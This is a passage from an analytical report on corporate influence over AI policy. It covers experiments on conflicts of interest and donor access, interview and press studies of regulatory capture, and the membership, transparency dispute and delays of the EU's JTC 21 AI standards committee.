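The same caution applies to the experiment by Barrios and colleagues, who told participants its purpose at the start. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists, whose response rates were 18% and 8%. Each participant read nine short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a randomly assigned possible conflict of interest and reported how it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28%.

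Two of the descriptions resemble research that depends on technology companies. One was about the effects of a ride-sharing company's arrival in a city. Trust fell by 20% when participants learned that the data were private, and by 27% if the paper also favoured the industry. The other was about a digital payments platform and used data from a credit card company. Trust fell by 52%, the largest drop in the experiment, if the credit card company could review the paper before release, but rose by 12% if it had given up that right.

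The size of a payment mattered much less. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust in a paper on a trading strategy by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. If readers judged AI research the same way, a company's control over conversation logs would worry them more than the size of its grants.

These percentages are approximate. Participants chose among seven phrases, and the researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% drop and "seriously" less as a 50% drop. When they asked the language model GPT-4o to convert the same phrases to percentages, it gave 50% and 75%. They report that the comparisons between types of conflict do not depend on which percentages are used.

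Barrios and colleagues also argue that the 28% fall understates how much a conflict reduces trust in a paper, because readers who suspect that some papers have conflicts already trust every paper a little less before any disclosure. If *r* is the fall in trust after disclosure and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts, the full discount is *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)). They found potential conflicts in 39% of papers in a leading economics journal. With *r* = 0.28 and *λ* = 0.39, the discount is 0.28 / 0.72, or 39%. Researchers without conflicts also lose some trust, because readers who doubt the disclosures cannot tell them apart from the rest. Only 2% of the economists thought that their profession disclosed conflicts properly.

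People may also discount research with conflicts of interest less in practice than they report in surveys. Barrios and colleagues cite a study of a database of important research selected for family doctors, in which disclosing a conflict lowered a paper's chance of selection by 7% to 16.5%. They suspect that the selectors were reluctant to offend powerful colleagues, but expressing distrust may also be easier than acting on it.

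Readers can discount only the conflicts they know about, and social media researchers often left theirs undeclared. Paying through another organisation also makes a conflict harder to see. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* reports a survey of 1,580 people about the charity Cancer Research UK, Philip Morris International and a foundation funded by the tobacco industry. People trusted the foundation more before they understood where its money came from. A think tank that does not name its donors may gain trust in the same way.

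None of these experiments showed readers a study of AI funded by an AI company. Smithsonian magazine's *People Don't Trust Scientific Research When Companies Are Involved* describes how science in general loses credibility when industry pays for it. In ANU Reporter (2024), the researcher Kimin Eom warns that technology companies' money could have this effect on AI research, but the underlying study was about scientists' financial motives in general.

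### Donors, business and what officials hear

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 congressional offices to request meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to one party and had not yet sponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members, who had all given money to political campaigns, had agreed to attend. Each email described them, at random, as either "local campaign donors" or "local constituents". Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, recorded whom each office sent to the meeting.

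| Outcome | "Donors" (64 offices) | "Constituents" (127 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the member of Congress | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| Met the member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Met any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Met anyone | 48.4% | 43.3% |

The donor label had little effect on whether an office granted a meeting, but a large effect on who attended. Senior officials attended in 12 of the 64 offices told about donors and in 7 of the other 127. Chance would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.005), though with so few meetings the size of the effect is uncertain. The emails did not claim that anyone had given money to the representative, so Kalla and Broockman expect that people who give large cheques in person get at least as much access.

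More access did not visibly change policy. Nine representatives sponsored the bill during the study, the same share in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. With so few sponsors, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Kalla and Broockman also cannot tell why the label worked. Offices may have hoped for donations, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue.

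In a later experiment, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*) sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. This is compatible with the earlier result. Officials have a legal duty to answer a records request, but members of Congress can choose whom to meet, so donations can have more influence on who gets a meeting.

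Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed the senior staff who advise members on legislation. In August 2016, 101 of them responded, a rate of 9.6%. Staff might not admit that donors sway them, so the researchers used a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative or a staffer from the other party, and reported how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign.

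Staff with the short list counted 2.84 items on average, and those with the longer list counted 3.30. The difference suggests that about 45% had gained a new perspective from a donor group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to about 98%, so the true share is very uncertain. The researchers describe these staff as having changed their opinion after a contribution, but the wording also fits staff who learned something useful from a group whose donation made no difference.

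Their other experiment asked staff to imagine receiving letters about a bill. Of the staff who imagined letters from employees of a large local company, 62% thought the letters represented constituents' opinions very or somewhat well, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a non-profit citizens' group. The gap is large, but each group had only 17 to 36 staff, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. Staff were not significantly more likely to mention the employees' letters to their boss than the constituents' letters.

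In the same survey, staff who relied more on business and conservative groups were worse at estimating what their constituents wanted. This is only a correlation, because staff choose whom to rely on. One explanation, based on the letters experiment, is that staff mistake the views of a company's employees for those of the whole district. AI companies may find this mistake harder to exploit than carmakers or hospitals do, since most districts have no large AI developer.

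### Why these results stop short of AI rules

Extinction warnings could change what officials do without changing the public's concerns. Survey respondents can rate every risk nine out of ten, but officials have limited time. A briefing about losing control of AI can take up an afternoon that would otherwise go to hiring software, and a committee can hold only so many meetings before its deadline. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals that leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

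Company investment and warnings of extinction both grew after ChatGPT appeared. This timing also cannot show whether one caused the other, because, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out, ChatGPT itself may explain both.

Researchers could use Kalla and Broockman's method to test whether warnings about catastrophic AI risks distract legislators from AI's present harms. They could send a briefing on such risks to a random half of legislative offices and a briefing on an unrelated subject to the rest, then count the questions and amendments each group produces about present harms. If the offices that received the AI briefing produced fewer, that would be evidence of distraction.

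An agency could also test whether a company's name affects how officials treat its comments in a consultation. Two officials would read every comment on a draft, one with the commenter's name visible and one without, and chance would decide which official saw the name on each comment. Each would recommend which changes to accept before they conferred. If officials recommended accepting more changes from large companies when they saw the names, the names would be the likely reason. Every commenter would still get a fair hearing. But the test would not measure the advantage that companies gain by sending better or longer comments, which Wagner's theory of information capture describes.

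Standards committees are harder to study. A company with an expert on JTC 21 does not need help getting a meeting, so findings about donors' access have little bearing on it. The committee also works from the Commission's request, which limits how far its members' concerns can change the subjects it covers. The main difficulty is that there is only one JTC 21, so researchers cannot compare committees with and without a given company in the way that Kalla and Broockman compared 191 offices.

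## Interviews with policy insiders and studies of press reports

Researchers who cannot run experiments on AI policymaking can interview people who work in it or study press reports about it. Both methods reveal things that grant records miss, such as private dinners and arguments over which risks matter. But interviews are limited to what the interviewees know, and press studies to what reporters chose to cover.

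### Seventeen interviews on US policy

Wei and colleagues held their 17 online interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and four with people at European or British think tanks. The team found interviewees through their jobs, lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals. They looked for a mix of organisations and ideologies but did not sample at random, so their counts do not show what share of all experts would agree.

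Wei and colleagues showed each interviewee a table of ways companies might influence policy, let them add others, and asked which were most relevant to AI. They report that six channels came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would hand China the lead in AI |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
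| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories, which shapes what they study |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles or co-hosting events with news outlets |

Interviewees made several complaints about agenda-setting. An AI ethics researcher said attention to generated text and images left police, military and surveillance uses unexamined. Other interviewees worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the template for legislation. Another said companies treated demographic diversity in generated images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, although it was only a small part of the problem.

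One interviewee, discussing academic capture, described companies supporting researchers with "ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". This is industrial selection, the process Holman and Bruner modelled, and the remark suggests that people in AI policy recognise it.

Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the central tactic in Wagner's theory. This is weak evidence against the theory because the theory is about binding federal rules, and the United States had none in force for general-purpose AI.

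The counts partly measure recognition, since people are more likely to mention a channel after reading it in a list. The researchers also revised the table between interviews and asked about channels that companies were likely to use in future as well as those already in use. A count of 15 out of 17 therefore does not mean that 15 interviewees had seen the channel in use. The researchers asked interviewees whether they had personally seen each channel in use, and a count of those answers would have been better evidence.

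Two interviewees separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Bloomberg had reported the story in 2023, so both may have learned of it from the same article rather than from separate sources.

### What the interviewees feared

Most interviewees feared weak rules, including exemptions for particular companies and laws that put duties on businesses using AI models but not on the developers. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. An economist at a think tank said that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer partly disagreed, expecting large companies to seek laws requiring what they already did, so that only their competitors would have to spend more.

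Grantmakers at a foundation worried more about enforcement. They pointed to racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook and said regulators had let technology companies break old rules for up to ten years because the regulators did not understand what was happening.

No interviewee suggested that companies were trying to change the structure of regulation, for example by having a weak federal law override state laws. Interviews about a young policy field go out of date quickly, and by 2026 the committee Leading the Future was campaigning for a federal law that would override state laws, though not necessarily a weak one.

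Carpenter's capture test starts with a stated public interest, and the interviewees did not agree on one. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but views diverged on the others, which included innovation, competition and community empowerment. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that it was. The interviews are good evidence of which channels well-informed observers worry about, but they contain much less about whether any of those channels changed a rule.

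### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 "mechanisms" of capture and counted them in 100 news articles. To draft the list, seven experts combined their notes from ten months of weekly discussions of news stories about AI regulation with research on capture, including studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They revised the list as they applied it to articles.

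The 27 mechanisms fall into five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials taking jobs with companies they regulated
- market influence, such as setting standards in a consortium that excludes others
- elusion of law, such as disregarding existing rules
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as hype, sponsored research and publicity campaigns

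The researchers found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and debate, and elusion of law, which mostly involved disputes over antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. They also found narratives that justified capture in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that rules are red tape (15).

Birhane and colleagues' project page and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* both describe the 100 articles as published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. According to the paper's method section, only 75 of them fit this description, all from the news agency Reuters. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared articles. The two samples gave very different results.

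| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 articles from Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 10 | 2 |
| Articles with a revolving door between government and industry | 6 | 4 |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The researchers collected the forum articles because they contained mechanisms, so adding them to the Reuters articles produces a total that represents neither sample. The Reuters figure understates lobbying, which appeared in two of 75 articles, whereas advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up as a main channel in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. Lawsuits and fines are much more likely than private meetings to become news stories, so the high count for elusion of law may reflect what Reuters covers more than what companies do most.

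The search also affected the counts. Articles about summits will contain many narratives about innovation because summits produce speeches, while drafting and enforcement mostly happen at other times. The researchers kept only articles whose titles contained at least one listed word. The list included "antitrust", which made antitrust disputes more likely to appear, and the names of companies such as OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic or Mistral. Articles from early 2025, around the French summit, contained about three mechanisms each, up from two in the earlier periods. Companies may have become more active, but the period also covers the first weeks of a new US administration.

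The definitions matter even more, because any communication meant to influence an official counts as lobbying, and so as a mechanism of capture, whatever the company asked for. A company that lobbied for a stricter safety law would have raised the count of 249 by one. Some labels also require a legal judgement. For example, the researchers coded a "consent or pay" scheme, which makes users either accept the processing of their data or pay a fee, as a misinterpretation of the law.

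Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapped on 44 and had none in common on 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label on which they could not agree. For example, one researcher had labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government. The team narrowed the definition to explicit threats and removed the label. Discussion is a normal way to settle disagreements, but this team had also written the categories, and a second team given only the written definitions might well reach a different total. Birhane and colleagues report coder agreement more fully than Wei and colleagues, who say only that it was "very high".

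Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure the extent of capture or show that any mechanism affected a rule. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which may be right, but their counts do not support it. By Carpenter's test, the articles show industry action, but the study does not compare any rule before and after that action or identify what the public interest required in each case. The list of mechanisms is more useful than the numbers because an investigator could use it as a checklist when examining a single decision.

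### Safety claims as arguments against binding rules

Neither study explains how a company's safety work might itself help it avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, offer an explanation based on a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu distinguished avoiding a law from changing it, and used file-sharing networks designed to escape copyright law as an example of avoidance.

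Yew and Judge find avoidance in technologies that companies promote as protecting privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to find out whether people who had seen an online advertisement later bought something in a shop. The encryption kept each company from reading the other's customer data and gave them an argument that laws on personally identifiable information did not apply.

Their account of how companies change the law centres on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do. It has three steps:

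1. Companies describe the tests as rigorous and base voluntary commitments on them. If a model shows a dangerous capability, the company promises to add certain safeguards.
2. When legislators propose binding rules, the companies call the science of testing "nascent" and say it is too early to legislate in detail.
3. Companies and governments fund more research on testing. This makes the voluntary commitments look more credible, while the science remains new enough to justify further delay.

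Yew and Judge support the second step with companies' statements. In 2023 OpenAI told a government consultation that methods for evaluating risk were nascent. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in comments on SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, that the science's immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a similar sequence, in which the US government accepted testing led by industry expertise and much of the industry then fought SB 1047.

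However, the companies' two claims are compatible, because a test can be good enough to persuade a company to take precautions but too unreliable to justify a fine. In his letter, Amodei also saw benefits in pushing companies to invest in the science, which is an argument for some kind of law. In August 2024 Anthropic told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. So the quotation is poor evidence that Anthropic opposed binding rules.

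Yew and Judge's best evidence of influence concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave it outside the AI Act, and the final Act largely does, exempting free and open-source systems with exceptions such as high-risk uses. This does not show that Google caused the exemption, because academics and small developers who release their systems freely would have wanted it too. It also does not show that the exemption harmed the public.

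Yew and Judge accept that the technologies may protect people. They examine what a technology can do for a company, regardless of the company's intent, while Carpenter's test requires both intent and effect. Researchers could test Yew and Judge's account by collecting legislators' stated reasons for weakening or rejecting bills. If the "nascent science" argument appeared in those reasons only after companies had made it, and in similar words, company influence would be more likely.

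### The missing industry witnesses

None of the three teams interviewed current employees of the leading AI developers. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that builds general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues thank an anonymous employee of "a big corporation" for comments on their work, but those comments were feedback on a finished analysis. Yew and Judge used companies' published statements.

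The news articles include companies' views, but coders could count a company's defence as evidence against it. They coded the claim that companies "are better placed to uncover problems" as a narrative used to justify capture, under the heading that lawmakers misunderstand technology. Coders did not have to check whether the claim was true, which it sometimes is.

Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the interviews, and foundations including MacArthur and Luminate support the Dublin laboratory that led the news study.

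Company staff know what they asked for and which requests officials refused. A study that leaves out the refusals will make companies look more powerful than they are. But lobbyists have reasons to mislead, and may exaggerate their success to an employer and play it down to a researcher. A stronger study would therefore take one decision, such as the removal of a clause from a bill, and question the official, the lobbyist and an opponent separately. Researchers could then compare the three accounts with the drafts and letters, and use the same documents to check Wei and colleagues' observation that many companies support AI regulation in public but much less so in private.

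## Who sits on Europe's AI standards committee

Company employees, whose accounts are missing from the interview and press studies, take part in JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards. It is hard to establish how many. The membership list is on a password-protected platform and shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so even officials who can log in cannot see the experts' employers. Campaigners and the committee have each tried to count members by the interests they represent, and their counts produced different majorities.

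### Two counts

In a count published in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people involved in JTC21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, so 55% came from business. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society organisations. The other 29 fell into none of these categories. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

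In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group sent out a questionnaire on the nationality, gender and interests of the experts in the committee's working groups. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the exact share or the number of replies, and the results are on the same closed platform.

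| | Campaigners' count | Committee's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Method | Searching LinkedIn and other public pages | Asking members |
| People covered | 143 | Not public |
| Consultants | 24, counted with business | No public figure |
| Result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from outside industry |

The Commission has supported both versions, though it had no official statistics either time. In January 2025 it told the campaigners that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and in February 2026 it cited the questionnaire.

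Both counts could be accurate. The Commission put the committee at more than 200 experts, so the campaigners missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, and none of the 29 unclassified people worked for business, business would be a minority if at least 36 of the missing 57 came from outside it. That is plausible, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn and civil servants have little reason to. This difference seems a good reason to assume that some groups report their membership more readily than others, though the campaigners saw none.

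The treatment of consultants could also account for the whole difference. The campaigners counted them with companies, whereas the questionnaire had a category for independents, which self-employed consultants might well have chosen. If just seven of the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list had done so, the business count would have fallen from 78 to 71 and lost its majority. If all 24 had, 62% of members would have come from outside business. Neither treatment is clearly right, because consultants do not have to declare who pays them, and one may be advising a hospital while another advises a chatbot developer.

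Finally, some members may have been more likely to reply than others. The questionnaire came from a task group that is led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and aims to make the committee more inclusive, so members who care about that aim had more reason to answer. Suppose 110 of 200 members came from business, and 40% of them replied, compared with 60% of the other 90. There would be 44 replies from business and 54 from everyone else, so 55% of replies would come from outside business even though most members came from business.

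A business share of about half, including consultants, is consistent with both counts. JTC 21 could publish the number of replies, the response rate and the totals for each category, which would settle the question without naming anyone.

Neither count shows that the largest technology companies have a majority. More than half of the company representatives on the campaigners' list worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American firms, the same number as came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, Amazon two and Google at least one. The companies' interests also differ. DEKRA, a German firm that tests and certifies products, had two people on the list and would presumably gain from strict testing requirements.

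### Votes and drafting

The campaigners' stronger argument is that a few large companies have influence out of proportion to their numbers. The committee has five working groups, in which experts speak for themselves and agree on wording by consensus. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each delegation takes the position agreed by its country's mirror committee, so the membership of these national committees matters at least as much as that of JTC 21.

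Only a few national bodies publish lists of their members. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three such lists, which are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles because they are supposed to include every member.

| National AI committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI), 89 members | More than half | About 20% | 2 members |
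| Netherlands, 52 members | 30 members | – | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

Britain left the EU but still takes part in European standardisation. In both the French and British committees, civil society's share was less than half the 9% it had on the JTC 21 list, so it is weakest in the committees that decide how countries vote. These three countries may not be typical, though. "Industry" in a national committee includes hospitals' suppliers, small software firms and other businesses that would disagree with Microsoft about who should bear the cost of compliance.

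Four organisations have a right under EU law to take part on behalf of groups that standard-setting tends to neglect: ETUC for workers, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for smaller firms. They can attend and argue, but they cannot vote. By contrast, a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, if it pays the membership fees. A company with offices in ten countries can therefore try to influence ten national positions before the delegations meet, while a start-up with one office in Munich can try to influence only Germany's.

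Most members also do little of the work. An anonymous officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, the shares of members from business or civil society are a poor guide to whose wording ends up in a draft, because one diligent author has more influence on it than dozens of people who only receive the emails.

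Some drafting happens outside the committee. In autumn 2024 JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a list of the committee's projects, which was unusual for a standards committee. More than a third of the drafts were highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. The list named an editor for seven of those international standards, and six of them represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Büthe and Mattli predict that early authors will gain most, and company employees had often edited the earlier text on these projects.

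However, smaller interests hold some important posts. SBS leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important subjects in the Commission's request. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The campaigners themselves argue that the leader of an ISO or IEC working group has significant power because that person determines whether there is consensus. By the same reasoning, SBS has considerable influence in Europe.

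### What insiders describe

The campaigners also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. One anonymous expert with long experience described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and express very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until one realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case on the record, in which a company's expert defended a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

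The practice need not be improper, since colleagues would not normally contradict each other in public. But a consensus process depends on judging how widely a view is held. Because the committee identifies speakers only by name and country, a chair could mistake one company's position for the view of seven countries. Publishing employers' names would solve this problem without excluding anyone.

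Several other accounts are also anonymous. Sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. An expert on JTC 21 recalled working group meetings with no other European present, although standards were being written in Europe partly so that Europeans would take part. Another expert explained that a delegate can abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object", or ask a question at a useful moment. None of these claims identifies a date, draft or company, so outsiders cannot check them. The witnesses asked for anonymity partly because of the committee's confidentiality rules.

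There is better evidence that large companies do more of the work, because people who agree on little else confirm it. Hallensleben, the chair, said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". Natalia Giorgi of ETUC called following the work "a full-time job". Experts usually pay for their own travel, and one from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a former participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the start.

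Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. In February 2024 the company and the Irish standards body hosted a meeting of the full committee at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The rules require heads of delegation to present the position their national committee has agreed. They may still influence that position while the national committee is forming it, because they tend to know the work best. Hosting and sponsorship show that the companies were willing to pay for meetings, but don't prove that they influenced the committee's decisions.

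Civil society's few experts said they took an active part in working groups and had improved the protection of fundamental rights, although Dornier wanted to see the votes before judging whether their participation had an effect. The published account includes no reply from the companies to the allegations. It gives almost no examples of companies weakening a clause, apart from disputes over ISO texts such as ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission judged unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules.

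### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) tried to get the committee's records before it complained about the secrecy. In May 2025 it used the EU's law on access to documents to ask the European Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects, which SBS leads. The Commission answered in August that it neither received nor held them. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission described transparency as a key principle of standards organisations but said that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes widely.

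The Commission could not have supplied the affiliations, because the platform does not record them. Its refusal to release the other documents is harder to accept, because five officials in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act, and a few others, can log in to the committee's folders. The Commission argues that CEN and CENELEC hold those documents. That may be right in law, but it means officials can read files that the public cannot get from the Commission. The campaigners were entitled to ask the Commission to reconsider its refusal but did not.

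By then they had gone to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July 2025. Their legal argument started from *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. If private committees write EU law, they argued, the Commission must make sure that the committees work openly. They wanted it to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
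- make consultants declare their interests and name their clients
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance between business and other interests

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her letter announcing it, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, describes the drafters' task as involving "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found that hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgment, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail. She put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of members and their employers.

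In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted a "central role" for itself before, during and after drafting, but said that the standards bodies remained responsible for the technical content. It also called industry's role "central" and rejected treating JTC 21 like one of its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Companies that provide AI systems could not meet that condition, so the committee would lose the people who know most about those systems.

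That is a good objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but the campaigners had mainly asked for disclosure. Requiring Microsoft's experts to disclose their employer would exclude nobody. The Commission's reply on disclosure was much weaker. It said that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the standards they produce, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. A working draft might reduce sales of the finished standard if it were close enough to the final text, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would.

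In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft standard from the committee, JTC 21, and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how they fitted together. For earlier laws, the Commission had used the consultancy EY to assess draft standards. Because EY has several people on JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI drafts and gave the job to its own staff.

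In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's oversight but left transparency unresolved. She asked whether the Commission had any legal means of making the standards bodies more open, and requested a meeting by mid-June.

The European Ombudsman cleared the Commission of maladministration on 25 November. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains that she found the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions for doing so.

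The decision gives some support to both the Commission, which had done its job, and the campaigners, who were right that outsiders can see too little. But it does not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and they came six weeks after the first AI standard, EN 18286, had taken legal effect.

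### Late standards and postponed duties

The committee's slowness affected the law. The Commission's revised deadline for the standards was August 2026, the same month most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Even a standard delivered on time would have come too late to help firms prepare, because the Commission still had to assess it.

Because the standards were late, CEN-CENELEC also adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 that gave control of the text to a smaller group of experts who were "already active". These were most likely to be people whose employers had paid for their time, although active experts from consumer groups and trade unions could also qualify.

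The Commission also proposed changing the law so that companies would have to follow the high-risk rules only once standards and other support tools were available, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) summarised that December. The Commission drew on a public consultation, a panel of small and medium-sized firms and a "reality check" at which companies and others described their experience with the Act. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published the final amendments on 24 July, days before the high-risk rules were due to take effect. The amendments postponed those rules and extended some of the Act's relief for small firms to slightly larger ones.

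A fair argument for postponement is that complying without a standard is hardest for small companies with no legal department. But late standards did not make postponement inevitable, because the Commission could have written common specifications, and it said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

The proposed link to standards would also have created a bad incentive, because a company that wanted its duties to start later would have benefited from every month of delay in a committee where its own employees sat. Most of the delay came before the proposal, so this incentive cannot explain it. Companies could have expected late drafts to lead to a postponement anyway, but they could not have been sure of it, and a postponement would have hurt firms that had already invested in compliance.

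The evidence that anyone deliberately delayed the standards is weak. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that some interviewees suspected large technology companies of slowing JTC 21 because they preferred to keep the work at ISO and IEC. The main example is the dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard for quality management, which delayed the start of that work by more than a year. An anonymous expert said American technology companies had pushed hard for the ISO/IEC standard.

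Both sides prolonged the dispute. The companies could have ended it by giving way, and their opponents by accepting a text that did not meet the Act's requirements. The Commission's later assessment of ISO/IEC 42001 confirmed that the experts who held out were right, but their resistance also added to the delay. This dispute, the best documented, concerned quality management, the subject of EN 18286. It therefore delayed the standard that was finished first, and cannot by itself explain why the others were later.

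The delay has more ordinary explanations. Because the Commission requested the standards before the Act had passed, drafters spent more than a year working towards requirements that could still change. After a review in February 2025, the Commission sent them back to problems they had not solved, in a subject new to harmonised standards. Reaching consensus among more than 200 experts would be slow even if they all wanted to finish.

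The postponement comes closer to meeting Carpenter's capture test than most of the allegations about AI rules. The Act's original dates clearly show what legislators thought the public interest required, and the amendments moved those dates in a direction that suited many providers. But there is no proof that companies deliberately slowed the committee and that this caused an appreciable part of the delay. A researcher could look for it in the comments on each draft, by checking whether the same companies' experts repeatedly reopened points that the group had settled, and whether those drafts took longer than the rest. CEN and CENELEC have the comments, but a researcher would also need to know who employed each expert.

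## ISO's definition of risk and why the EU rejected it

Members of JTC 21 disagreed for more than a year over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from SC 42, the international committee on AI. The standard defines risk as any uncertainty that could make an organisation's results better or worse than expected, while the AI Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Commission decided that the international standard could not support the law, and JTC 21 wrote a separate one. Much of both texts is public, so outsiders can compare them, which is rarely possible with AI standards.

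### Who runs SC 42

SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025 and was working on another 61, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). National standards bodies from 49 countries could vote, and another 26 observed. The committee had more than 800 experts, about 250 of whom attended a typical full meeting. Wael William Diab chairs the committee, and his term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

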